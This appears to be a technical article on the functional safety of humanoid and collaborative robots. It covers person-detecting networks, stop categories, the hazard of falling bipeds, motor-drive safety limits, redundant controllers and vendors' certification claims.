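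Sensors in the room have a wider view. Sensory Robotics' SR-1, which the safety organisation UL has certified, adds 3D sensors to an existing robot cell, according to University of Cincinnati's *Fences down, human-robot collaboration up for Sensory Robotics* (2026). People can still be hidden from such sensors by a machine or the robot itself. Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues at NIST extended a system of several laser scanners to keep track of the areas hidden from them as well (*Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, 2012). A humanoid loses the protection of room sensors when it walks into a room that has none.

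The robot would then have to rely on its own sensors to keep a safe distance from people. The G1 at Siemens also stops for obstacles that its onboard laser sensor detects, but Ding and colleagues left this function out of their safety argument because nobody has established how reliable it is.

### Why a network that detects people is hard to rate

Ordinary safety sensors detect objects without distinguishing people from other things, so the robot slows down for a cart as it would for a person. The unnecessary slowdown wastes time but is safe. A neural network can tell a person from a cart and locate the head and hands, so the robot has to slow down less often, but the network can also fail to detect someone.

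Such a network should be easier to rate than the model that moves the robot, because an engineer can define the correct answer: whether a person is present, and where. But a controller that checks the scene every 4 ms makes 900,000 checks an hour. To stay below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, only about one check in 10¹² may result in a dangerous failure. Test recordings are far too short to show this directly, and successive video images are so similar that they hardly count as separate tests. A second copy of the network adds little protection because it would tend to miss the same people.

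In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) tested four kinds of deep-learning network with a depth camera and a KUKA arm that tightened screws on an engine block. Depth errors stayed below about 15 cm within 4 m of the camera, but exceeded half a metre for some body parts at 6 m. One method failed to detect the person in certain poses. The best method shortened the arm's work cycle by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner. The trial involved one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller stress that their system is not certified.

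In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) calculated a failure rate. Their networks locate 13 of a person's joints in camera images, use the last two seconds of movement to predict the next 0.4 seconds, and draw a sphere around each predicted joint. The researchers set the size of the spheres using a method called conformal prediction. They compared predictions with recorded movements not used in training, then scaled the spheres to contain 99.99% of the true positions. A separate program lets the robot arm make its next movement only if it could still stop without entering the space where the person might be.

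The researchers then took the predictions that had failed in a test and replayed them 265 billion times at random positions around a simulated arm. In four cases, the arm hit the person although the program had judged the movement safe. From this they calculated an upper bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, just within the limit for PL d. When they used the network's own uncertainty estimates without the calibration step, the bound was 0.016 per hour, or about one failure every 62 hours.

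Thumm and colleagues call their result necessary but not sufficient for PL d. The system has only one channel, so a single fault can disable it, and it assumes exactly one person is present. All the test movements came from one person in a public dataset. A monitor for unfamiliar input flagged only 2 of the 436 failed predictions. The simulated person spent 2.3 minutes of each hour in the arm's path. If failures rise in proportion to that time, the bound for someone in the path for the whole hour would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is PL a.

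A designer can already use such a network to add caution, for example by slowing the robot early, while a certified scanner still triggers the stop. If the network misses someone, the scanner can still stop the robot. But with this setup the robot has to keep the scanner's longer distance, which loses most of the time savings.

### The Mantis MR-1

The testing company SGS has certified the MR-1, a fast robot arm with built-in person detection, to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, according to its maker, Mantis Robotics, in *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026). Mantis says the arm carries 5 kg, reaches 900 mm, moves at up to 10 m/s and adjusts its speed when its range sensors detect moving objects nearby. It also says that all 47 safety functions meet PL d and that no other fenceless, high-speed industrial arm had such a certificate before.

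The announcement gives no stopping time or sensor range, so nobody can calculate the MR-1's separation distance from it. But the arm can hardly use its top speed close to people. Even if it reacted within 50 ms and braked at ten times the acceleration of gravity, it would travel about 1 m before stopping from 10 m/s, while the person covered another 0.24 m. Mantis credits "Physical AI" but doesn't explain whether a neural network plays any part in the certified stop, so the certificate isn't evidence that a learned detector can reach PL d. Mantis also presents the technology as a basis for humanoids, but the MR-1 is an arm and doesn't have to keep its balance when it stops.

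### When the robot has to touch someone

Separation monitoring does not allow contact (*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, 2022). It therefore cannot protect a person whom a care robot is helping out of a chair, because the robot is touching the person throughout the task.

A robot can hand over an object if it stops first. An arm can hold out a cup and stay still while the person takes it. The humanoid in the example above would have to stop about 2 m away and wait for the person to walk up to it, which would be little help to someone who can't stand.

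To work any closer to people, the robot must meet the force and pressure limits for contact. Bricher and Müller combined the two methods. When a person came within the separation distance, their robot arm slowed to a speed that met the contact limits and kept working. The sensor then ensures that the robot is slow enough when a collision happens, rather than preventing the collision. The switch to the lower speed must itself be a safety function, because any collision after a missed detection would be at full speed.

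The distance formulas also do not protect people from a robot that falls over after it has stopped. ISO 13855 excludes falls due to gravity, and a toppling humanoid of average height can hit someone more than 1.6 m away.

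## Why can a humanoid not simply be switched off?

A two-legged robot falls over without power, and a protective stop only helps if the robot is harmless once it has stopped. Designers of other machines usually ensure this by cutting the power. A conveyor coasts to a halt, and an industrial arm has joint brakes that close when the current fails.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

EN 60204-1, the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The table follows Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*

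| Stop category | While the machine is stopping | Once it has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | power off at once | power off |
| 1 | power on, so that the motors can brake | power off |
| 2 | power on, so that the motors can brake | power on |

The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. Under EN 60204-1, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment, as a manual from the motor maker JVL explains. Both categories leave the machine without power.

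Power-off is a good safe state because nothing has to keep working to maintain it. A contactor, the heavy-duty switch that supplies the motors, needs current to stay closed, so a cut wire or a failed controller stops the machine just as a stop command does. Ding and colleagues, the Siemens researchers who put a Unitree G1 behind a light curtain, call such machines fail-passive. They cite a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine's emergency stop to show how reliable the method is.

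| Part of the safety function | Reference design | Dangerous failures per hour | In the G1's work cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | light curtain and button |
| Evaluation | safety controller | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | safety controller |
| Reaction | two contactors that cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | radio link and balancing controller |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | unknown |

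Under ISO 13849-1, the total is one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or 15,500 years. The IEC 62061 method gives a higher rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in about 81 million hours, mainly because its rate for the contactors is five times as high. Both results are good enough for the top grades, PL e and SIL 3. The humanoid can't use the contactors, because cutting its power is dangerous in itself.

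### What a fall can do to a person

An 80 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 m releases

E = mgh = 80 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 630 J.

In the contact model used for force limits, an impact at the chest's 280 N limit transfers about 1.6 J to the chest. The robot's fall releases roughly 400 times as much energy. Much of it goes into the floor and the robot's joints, and the share that reaches a person depends on which part of the robot hits them, but even 1% would be about four times the 1.6 J.

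Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned in the Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint that a humanoid without power could crush someone. If a robot of average height (163 cm) topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s. If its joints go slack, it crumples and lands closer to its feet. In both cases, it may come to rest on someone. An 80 kg robot weighs 785 N, more than five times the clamping limit for the chest.

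*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids by type. Falls onto a person are the most common, with 18 cases (14.3%), followed by 15 blows from an arm or the trunk. These are shares of the recorded events, so they don't show how often a humanoid falls on someone per hour of work.

Leaving the power on can also injure people. A G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd in China, and a man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it. The robot thrashed on the ground and kicked him in the nose, according to Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*. Eren Chen, who says he works for the robot maker Booster Robotics, blamed training that rewards the robot for getting up by any means. Cutting the power would have been right once the robot was on the ground. A biped's safety controller must therefore determine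 the robot's posture before it can select a safe response, which makes the posture sensors part of the safety function.

### A certified command and an uncertified stop

In the Siemens experiment, the G1 carried small cubes between two workstations along a conveyor. When someone interrupts the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a certified safety controller sends the robot a stop message by radio using PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers each message and checks it for errors. If the robot receives no valid message for 192 ms, it treats the link as lost and must also stop. Engineers can calculate failure rates for this part of the system with established methods, but Ding and colleagues have not yet done so for the components in their cell.

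The message arrives at a control program on the G1's onboard Linux computer, which is not safety-rated hardware. The program commands a halt, and the balancing controller then has to bring the robot to a stable standstill. Nobody has established how often it fails to do so, so the failure rate of the whole safety function is unknown. Better sensors would not change this. If people triggered one stop an hour and the robot fell in one stop in a thousand, the dangerous failure rate would be 10⁻³ per hour even with a perfect light curtain.

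Harder braking doesn't necessarily make the stop safer. Ding and colleagues point out that an abrupt halt can disturb the robot more than the balancing controller can correct, so the stop itself causes a fall. A walking robot has to put a foot ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest. In the simplest model, the necessary distance is

d = v√(h/g),

where v is the walking speed and h the height of the centre of mass. With h = 0.8 m, the foot must land 0.29 m ahead at 1 m/s and 0.57 m ahead at 2 m/s. If a box or someone's leg is in that spot, the robot needs another way to recover its balance.

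The table shows how long each step of the stop takes.

| Step | Time (ms) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 | data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 | settings |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 | measurement |
| Radio link delivers the message | 30–39, at most 192 | measurement; time limit in the settings |
| Robot receives and handles the message | 5–20 | measurement |
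| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 | video measurement |

Ding and colleagues give 1.1 s as the worst case, but this leaves out the 192 ms limit, which they treat as the upper bound on the radio delay. The worst case should therefore be 1.27 s, the sum of the longest times with that limit included. The last two steps, which nobody can yet certify, take up to 1.02 s of this total.

The researchers interrupted communication in four ways: they switched off the radio access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired connection behind the access point, and stopped the safety controller. They tried each method three times, and in all 12 trials the G1 came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s. The slowest trial took longer than the stated worst case. Twelve trials are too few to show that falls are rare. If the robot fell in 20% of such stops, it would still have about a 7% chance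 of getting through all 12 without falling. Ding and colleagues have not yet published a full set of stopping distances or figures on how often the system stops the robot unnecessarily.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the company first gave its humanoid Digit a remote emergency stop and then added an external safety controller. Digit fell when communication with that controller failed. Agility later put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which also responds to a lost connection.

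### Is a balanced standstill category 1 or category 2?

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's stop to category 1, but say that a firm answer depends on whether and when the robot's power goes off. Their own description fits category 2 better, because they define the safe state as standing in balance rather than collapsing without power, and the robot needs power to stay standing. The category matters for the cell's emergency stop button because EN 60204-1 does not accept category 2 for an emergency stop.

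A biped could achieve a category 1 stop by first moving into a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting or kneeling. Agility Robotics announced on Business Wire in 2025 that Digit's new stop is category 1, with power going off after the robot has stopped, and that its safety controller provides functions at PL d. The PL d rating doesn't cover balancing, which must keep working until the power goes off.

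The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive in early 2027, is more flexible about stops. According to the text on EUR-Lex, a machine may keep its power after an operational stop if the stop condition is "monitored and maintained". An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. The stopping rules don't apply to a machine's travelling function. However, under a separate rule, an interruption of the power supply must not lead to a hazardous situation. A blown fuse could make a standing biped fall, so a powered standstill alone can hardly satisfy that rule when people are within reach.

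### Predicting whether a stop will work

A humanoid that can stop safely while standing may be unable to do so in the middle of a reach or a step. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a method that trains a neural network to estimate whether an emergency stop begun at a given moment would succeed. Three members of the Siemens group behind the G1 experiment also worked on the paper.

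The stop itself is a fixed program, the fallback controller, which brings the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a set position. For a robot in state x (its posture, speed and position), the researchers define safe stoppability as a probability:

V(x) = P(the robot reaches the final stance within T_max and stays safe until then).

"Safe" means the robot does not fall, hit anything it shouldn't or exceed its joint limits. A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least α, a threshold the designer chooses. Because the definition depends on the fallback controller, changing that controller can make a stoppable state unstoppable.

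Testing every state on a real robot would break it, so the researchers use simulation. They record a G1 as it picks up an object from a conveyor cart, walks to another place and puts it down. They load a recorded state into the simulator, start the fallback controller and label the state safe or unsafe based on the outcome. They train a network on these labels, find where its errors are largest, collect more states from similar parts of the task and retrain it. In simulation, they began with three runs of the task and added three in each round.

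The table compares this targeted sampling with sampling at regular intervals. A safe state is one from which the simulated stop succeeded.

| Test | Sampling | Labelled states used in training | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | targeted, 54 runs | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation | regular, 30 runs | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation | regular, 54 runs | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
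| Real robot | targeted, 33 runs | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot | regular, 33 runs | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

PRISM needs about 40% less data for similar accuracy. On the real robot, it recognised 94.1% of unsafe states but raised a false alarm in 30% of safe ones. That test used only five runs of the task, and the correct answers seem to have come from simulating stops from recorded states. The test therefore shows that the network can handle real sensor data, but not that the real robot would have stopped or fallen as predicted.

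In the training data, sampled at regular intervals, about 28% of the simulated states and 35% of the states from the real robot were unsafe, meaning that the fallback controller itself would fail. Most failures were upper-body collisions while the legs stood still, because the fallback controller moves the arms to their set position without accounting for the conveyor or other objects. A better fallback controller might avoid many of these collisions. The results are weaker evidence about falls while walking, the hazard that makes a humanoid's emergency stop difficult.

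A grippier floor made falls more likely and the network less reliable. In a separate simulated test, the network recognised 88.8% of unsafe states under normal conditions but only 74.7% when friction was high. Sun and colleagues explain that when a foot can't slip a little, the robot's forward movement becomes a tipping movement. The network had not learned to account for this. A rubber mat in a factory might have a similar effect.

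A network like this can also indicate a better moment to stop, for example once the arm is clear of the conveyor, but every half-second of waiting adds 0.8 m to the separation distance. If the network instead stops the robot before it enters an unstoppable state, false alarms reduce working time. Sun and colleagues leave integrating the network into the robot's switching logic for future work.

### Does 99% accuracy satisfy SIL 2?

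Sun and colleagues claim that their monitor can satisfy SIL 2, arguing that reliability above 99% meets the requirements. Their evidence is a simulated test with a very cautious threshold, in which the monitor recognised 99.38% of unsafe states. At that setting, it would also raise a false alarm in 37.95% of safe states.

For a safety function that people trigger often, SIL 2 allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Accuracy is a share of states, and converting it to an hourly rate requires knowing how often the robot has to stop. Suppose someone triggers one stop an hour, 28% of moments are unstoppable, and the monitor prevents harm in every unsafe state it recognises. With 0.62% of unsafe states missed, the rate is

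1 × 0.28 × 0.0062 ≈ 0.0017 dangerous failures per hour,

or one every 24 days. This is about 1,700 times the upper limit for SIL 2. With the real robot's figures (35% unsafe and 5.9% missed), there would be one every two days.

The 99% figure resembles another requirement in IEC 61508, for functions that act no more than once a year. For these, the standard counts failures per demand, and SIL 2 allows one failure in 100 to 1,000 demands. A stop that people trigger whenever they walk past a robot acts more often than that. ISO 13849-1 excludes such rarely needed functions, according to ISO (2023). Even under the more lenient per-demand measure, the real robot's 94.1% would be too low for SIL 2. The monitor would also need suitable hardware and a controlled development process, and the fallback controller would have to be reliable. PRISM may help engineers find and fix situations in which a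 stop fails, but its accuracy doesn't establish a SIL.

### Remedies

A wide, heavy base on wheels removes most of the problem. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base to keep the centre of mass low. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the Wall Street Journal that the robot "will not fall", which is too strong. A robot on wheels tips if it brakes harder than

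a = g × d/h,

where h is the height of its centre of mass and d the horizontal distance from there to the edge of the base. With d = 0.3 m and h = 0.5 m, it can brake at up to 5.9 m/s². If it lifts a load and leans forward so that d = 0.2 m and h = 1 m, the limit falls to 2 m/s². The designer can keep the robot within such limits and fit brakes that hold the arms when the power fails. A category 0 or 1 stop is then possible again. The robot can't climb stairs, but many warehouses and factories don't need it to. A base that balances on two wheels has the same problem as legs.

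Reducing a humanoid's mass makes a fall less severe but doesn't bring it within the contact limits. A 20 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.4 m still releases 78 J, about 50 times the 1.6 J limit for the chest. A robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 m would have to weigh about 200 g or less to stay within that limit. A light robot is still much less likely to crush someone and is easier to push away.

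A two-legged robot can try to control how it falls. David Reger, the founder of the German company Neura Robotics, told the Wall Street Journal how its 80 kg humanoid 4NE1 reacts to a fault such as an unresponsive knee. The robot first tries to recover its balance. If that fails, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building, which should reduce the area in which it can hit someone. But a straight drop of 0.8 m still releases 630 J unless the legs absorb the energy on the way down. To limit its kinetic energy to 1.6 J, the robot would have to descend at 0.2 m/s, which takes 4 s. Its joints would have to support it during the descent, but the fault may be in one of them.

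Research on falling has mostly focused on protecting the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a learned controller that turns the robot and extends an arm to absorb the impact. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, it reduced the peak force between the robot and the ground by 68.3% compared with a controller that kept trying to walk. The arm that protects the robot may endanger someone standing next to it.

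Padding can help even when the power fails. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports real falls of a PM01 humanoid after slips, collisions with obstacles and power cuts. With soft protectors, the robot kept working, and the pressure over most of the contact area stayed below 10 MPa (1,000 N/cm²). That threshold is still three to four times the impact pressure limits for the chest. The robot fell onto the ground rather than onto a person, so the tests don't show what pressure a person would experience. They do show that padding designed to protect the robot can't be assumed to protect people.

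Most factories that use humanoids near workers will have to rely on barriers for now. Agility says that every Digit it has deployed works behind barriers whenever the robot's movement or stability could endanger employees. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) reports that Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said at a trade show that year that no humanoid could yet safely share a space with people, even if they didn't touch the same objects. A barrier must either withstand a falling robot or stand far enough away that the robot can't fall on someone on the other side. ISO is preparing a standard for robots that balance actively, ISO 25785-1, which it expects to publish by mid-2028, according to the Wall Street Journal.

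Agility wants to remove the barriers with Digit 5, which it presented on 15 September 2026 as a humanoid for work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* that the robot moves away, stops or sits down when it detects someone. It sits when a person comes very close, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, which adds that the first customers should get access in the first half of 2027. If the seated posture is stable, the power could be cut without the robot falling. But Digit 5 must detect the person early enough to finish sitting down, and it needs power and a working balance controller until then. A buyer should therefore ask how long sitting down takes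 with a full load, and what happens if the power fails halfway.

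## How can hardware enforce limits whatever the model commands?

Suppose a humanoid is reaching for a shelf when a worker leans in, and the learned model commands the hand to move at 2 m/s through the space where her head now is. The command is a list of numbers, which a motion controller converts into joint targets. A motor drive (the electronics that supply each motor) converts those targets into current, and the motors and gears move the arm. Engineers can block or weaken the command at several points in this sequence.

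| Stage | What can block or weaken the command |
|---|---|
| Motion controller | a software filter |
| Motor drive | safety functions that limit speed, torque or position, or switch the torque off |
| Power supply | contactors |
| Motor and gears | maximum torque and speed, a slip clutch, a spring |
| Joint | a brake, an end stop |
| Hand | low mass, padding |

### Limits built into the mechanics

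A motor can produce only so much torque, which the gears multiply. If a shoulder joint can produce at most the torque τ, a hand at distance r pushes with at most

F = τ/r,

leaving gravity aside. To keep a hand 0.6 m from the shoulder below the 65 N clamping limit for the face, the designer could choose a motor and gears that produce no more than 39 N·m. But if the elbow bends and brings the hand to 0.3 m, the same torque gives 130 N. The designer therefore has to use the shortest distance at which the hand could trap someone.

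Gearing also affects how heavy the arm is in a collision. A motor's rotor with inertia J, behind gears with ratio N, adds

m = JN²/r²

to the effective mass of the hand. With J = 10⁻⁴ kg·m², a ratio of 100:1 and r = 0.6 m, it adds 2.8 kg. A ratio of 10:1 requires a stronger motor for the same torque, but even if its rotor has ten times the inertia, it adds only 0.28 kg.

1X, which makes the home humanoid NEO, uses strong motors with little gearing. 1X's *NEO’s Hands* gives ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1 for the tendons that move the fingers, compared with 100:1 or 200:1 in many other robot hands. At high ratios, friction in the gears hides contact forces from the motor. At low ratios, a person can push the fingers back, and the motor current shows roughly how hard the fingers are pressing. The disadvantage is that low gearing allows higher speeds. A motor that turns at up to 3,000 revolutions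 per minute can move a hand 0.6 m from the joint at 1.9 m/s with 100:1 gearing, but at 19 m/s with 10:1. A lightly geared arm may therefore need an electronic speed limit.

NEO also has covered joints and a soft polymer lattice around its body, according to 1X. iFixit lists a head injury criterion below 250 for the robot. This measure depends on how strongly and for how long a blow accelerates the head. It comes from car crash tests, where common limits are 700 and 1,000. A low value doesn't rule out a broken nose or a head trapped against a wall, and it means little without the speed and posture used in the test.

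Other mechanical parts protect against particular hazards. A slip clutch has two surfaces that a spring presses together, and they slide when the torque exceeds a set value. It works whatever the motor does, but the arm may drop its load. An elastic drive puts a spring between the gears and the limb. This softens the first peak of an impact, because the rotor's inertia acts on the limb only as the spring winds up, but it doesn't reduce the sustained force. An end stop prevents a joint from turning past a certain angle. It can keep a hand below face height, but then the robot can't reach a high shelf.

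Padding raises the permissible speed by making the contact softer. Under the contact formula, a 4 kg arm may move at up to 0.51 m/s when it hits a hand lying on a table. Padding with a stiffness of 25 N/mm lowers the combined stiffness from 75 to about 19 N/mm and doubles the permissible speed to 1.02 m/s. The padding must be able to compress by 11 mm, and it doesn't help if the robot hits someone with a box it is carrying.

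Some makers build weaker robots. Brad Porter, the head of Cobot, said in the Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint that the company's wheeled robots move at walking speed and have no crushing grip.

### Safety functions in the motor drive

Mechanical limits stay the same whether a robot is in an empty aisle or next to a person. Certified motor drives offer limits that an engineer can set and a safety controller can switch on when needed. The standard IEC 61800-5-2 defines these drive limits.

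| Function | What the drive does |
|---|---|
| Safe torque off (STO) | prevents the motor from producing torque |
| Safe stop 1 (SS1) | brakes the motor, then switches the torque off |
| Safe stop 2 (SS2) | brakes the motor, then monitors the standstill with the power on |
| Safely limited speed (SLS) | keeps the motor below a set speed |
| Safely limited torque (SLT) | keeps the motor below a set torque |
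| Safely limited position (SLP) | keeps the joint within a set range |
| Safe brake control (SBC) | controls the joint's brake |

STO, SS1 and SS2 correspond to stop categories 0, 1 and 2. Universal Robots (2018) specifies that its arms stay on their planned path during a category 2 stop. For robots that rely on power and force limiting, DGUV says designers usually need safe monitoring of speed, position and either torque or force. Speed matters even when the drive monitors force, because the robot keeps moving during its reaction time.

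Safe torque off (STO) blocks the signals that switch the drive's power transistors. A motor turns only if these transistors switch in the right sequence, so the learned model's commands no longer produce torque. If two transistors fail as short circuits, the motor may jerk through part of a turn but can't keep turning. The arm can still coast or drop, so it also needs its joint brakes. A biped falls if STO removes torque from its legs.

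Drives typically enforce a speed limit by monitoring the speed and stopping the motor when it gets too high, so the arm can briefly exceed the limit. For example, with a limit of 0.5 m/s, an acceleration of 10 m/s² and a drive reaction time of 20 ms, the hand reaches 0.7 m/s before it slows down. The engineer therefore has to set the limit below the permissible contact speed by the amount of this overshoot.

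The drive also needs to measure movement reliably. An encoder, the sensor that measures a joint's angle, may freeze and indicate a standstill while the arm is moving. Designers often fit one encoder to the motor and another to the joint and compare the readings. A mismatch can also reveal a broken gear or a slipping clutch.

### Two channels and the failures they share

A two-channel safety controller has two processors that evaluate the sensors separately. Each can trigger safe torque off (STO) through its own circuit, so a single failure doesn't disable the stop. The controller also tests itself, for example by switching an output off for less than a millisecond and checking the result. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such tests detect.

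Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in a million hours (λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour) and the robot runs for 20 years (T = 175,200 hours). If the channels are independent and have no self-tests, the average rate at which both fail is λ²T. Self-tests with diagnostic coverage DC reduce this to λ²(1 − DC)T, provided the robot stops as soon as a test finds a fault.

Some events disable both channels at once, such as a power surge, overheating, a blow that cuts both cables, or a programming error in both processors. IEC 62061 represents these common-cause failures by a factor β, the share of dangerous failures that affect both channels. The total rate for two identical channels is then approximately

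PFHd = (1 − β)² × λ²(1 − DC)T + βλ.

| Design | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two channels, no self-tests, no common causes | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two channels, 99% coverage, no common causes | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Two channels, 99% coverage, β = 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two channels, 99% coverage, β = 2% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

With β = 10%, common causes account for almost 99% of the remaining failures. Adding a third identical channel would barely help, but using separate power supplies, separate cable routes and different processor types would reduce these failures. ISO 13849-1 awards points for such measures, and a two-channel design needs at least 65 out of 100.

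The contactors in the Siemens emergency stop that Ding and colleagues cite show the same pattern. The calculation assumes diagnostic coverage of at least 99% and that 10% of failures have a common cause (β = 10%). If each contactor failed at a rate of 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, common causes alone would account for the pair's rate of 7.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### What independence requires

The learned model can be a common cause of failure if it affects both the dangerous movement and the function that should stop it. If both run on the same processor, for example, the model could overload it and delay the stop. The safety controller needs its own processor, memory, clock and power supply. It can share a cable with other devices if it uses a protocol such as PROFIsafe.

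The safety controller also needs its own encoders and person sensors. If it relies on the model's list of detected people, it will miss a crouching person whom the model mistakes for a box. If the two systems share a camera, the designer must treat a dirty lens as a common cause of failure in both.

The limits need write protection. In an older Universal Robots series, the joint torque limit is a factory setting that users can't change (Universal Robots, 2017). Users can change the joint speed limits in the safety setup, so the model must not have access to the account that controls it. A checksum over all the settings lets an inspector confirm that they match those in the certificate.

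The model may also be able to raise a limit indirectly. To detect a contact, a safety controller may subtract the weight of the load from the measured force. If the model reports a 10 kg load while the hand is empty, the controller could mistake 98 N of upward push against a person for that weight. Tool length and operating mode create similar problems. A simple rule closes these paths:

applied limit = min(certified limit, limit requested by the model).

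The model can then ask for less speed or force but never for more.

### Certified and announced designs

If a learned model commands a Universal Robots e-Series arm to exceed a safety limit, the arm stops and its drive power goes off. The arm's safety functions meet performance level d (PL d) in a category 3 design, so no single fault may disable them. TÜV NORD certified them, according to Universal Robots' *Safety description and functional safety details* (2022). The company's *Safety Functions Table* lists a dangerous failure rate below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each function. Adding Sonair's ultrasonic sensor, at up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, brings the total to at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. That is still within PL d, though it excludes any controller between the sensor and the arm.

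The certificate doesn't cover some hazards that matter for a humanoid. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, the safety system doesn't monitor the gripper, so the gripper could still crush a finger on a model's command. The arm's speed limits are also relative to its base. If the body walks at 1 m/s, a hand limited to 0.5 m/s could hit someone at 1.5 m/s.

Agility Robotics has published more about its safety design than most humanoid makers. The company says the onboard safety controller in its Digit robot can intervene if the main control system has a software error or makes a bad decision. In 2025, it also announced that Digit uses FailSafe over EtherCAT, a safety protocol comparable to PROFIsafe. Claims Journal reports that Digit robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, but barriers separate them from people, so those hours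 provide little evidence of how well a Digit protects someone standing next to it.

In Agility's Digit 5 robot, a separate safety controller triggers the response when a person gets too close, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Person detection will run on Nvidia's IGX Thor computer. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, told TecnoAndroid that this computer is part of a safety case the company is still building.

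IGX Thor is part of Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware and software that NVIDIA (2026) announced on 22 June. Its main chip contains powerful processors for neural networks and a "safety island", a group of smaller processors with their own inputs and outputs, power and clocks. Because the neural-network processors and the island share a chip, overheating or physical damage could still affect both. According to an NVIDIA product brief from February, a separate safety microcontroller on the circuit board also monitors faults and can trigger a response.

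| Design | Certified or assessed | Announced or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots e-Series | safety functions at PL d, certified by TÜV NORD | each gripper and task needs its own assessment |
| Digit before version 5 | safety controller at PL d, according to Agility | working near people without barriers |
| Digit 5 | controller and software still to undergo final certification | person detection, CE mark, work without barriers |
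| Halos for Robotics | TÜV SÜD inspected the chip and core software under a car standard | TÜV Rheinland's inspection for robots; core software in early access |
| 1X NEO | no certificate cited for the mechanical limits | soft body and low-energy drives, as the maker describes them |

Nvidia's product brief describes the chip as "compatible up to" SIL 2 for random hardware failures, or SIL 3 for the safety island, and NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* refers to "certifiable" hardware. Neither term means that a robot with the chip is certified. Nvidia also runs an accredited laboratory that inspects how customers have integrated Halos, but customers must then obtain certification from another body.

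### Should the two "brains" exchange context?

Nvidia's Amit Goel told the Wall Street Journal that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate "often and with much higher context". He said the system could then stop the robot when conditions are unsafe and otherwise let it keep working.

NVIDIA illustrates the benefit with a driverless forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's safety sensors mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so it slows to a crawl or stops. Halos adds cameras in the loading area and a neural network that detects people. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the area is clear, a program on the safety island temporarily switches off the forklift's own protection. The program restores it when someone enters or when a monitor finds that a camera image has become unreliable. TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept.

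The argument is stronger for humanoids than for forklifts because each needless stop could make a humanoid fall. Humanoids also have to touch things, and Melonee Wise, then at Agility, pointed out in Tech Briefs that mobile robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, which doesn't work for a robot built to handle objects. A safety controller that can't distinguish a box from a person must either block contact with both or allow it with both.

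But the forklift's protection now depends on the network. Suppose people enter the loading area ten times an hour while the protection is off, and the cameras miss one entry in 10,000. The forklift would then be unprotected with someone nearby once every 1,000 hours. That rate is 1,000 times the upper limit for PL d if each case counts as a dangerous failure. Running the final decision on the safety island doesn't change this, because the island's input still comes from the network.

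The monitor for unreliable images would have to catch most of these errors. Thumm and colleagues tested a similar monitor, which missed almost all failed predictions. Nvidia's monitor may do better, but its designers would need to measure how often it misses an error. Another part of the system forwards only events that arrive on time and meet a high confidence threshold. This prevents false alarms but could suppress an uncertain or delayed detection of a person. When a safety function is uncertain whether someone is there, it should respond as if it had detected a person.

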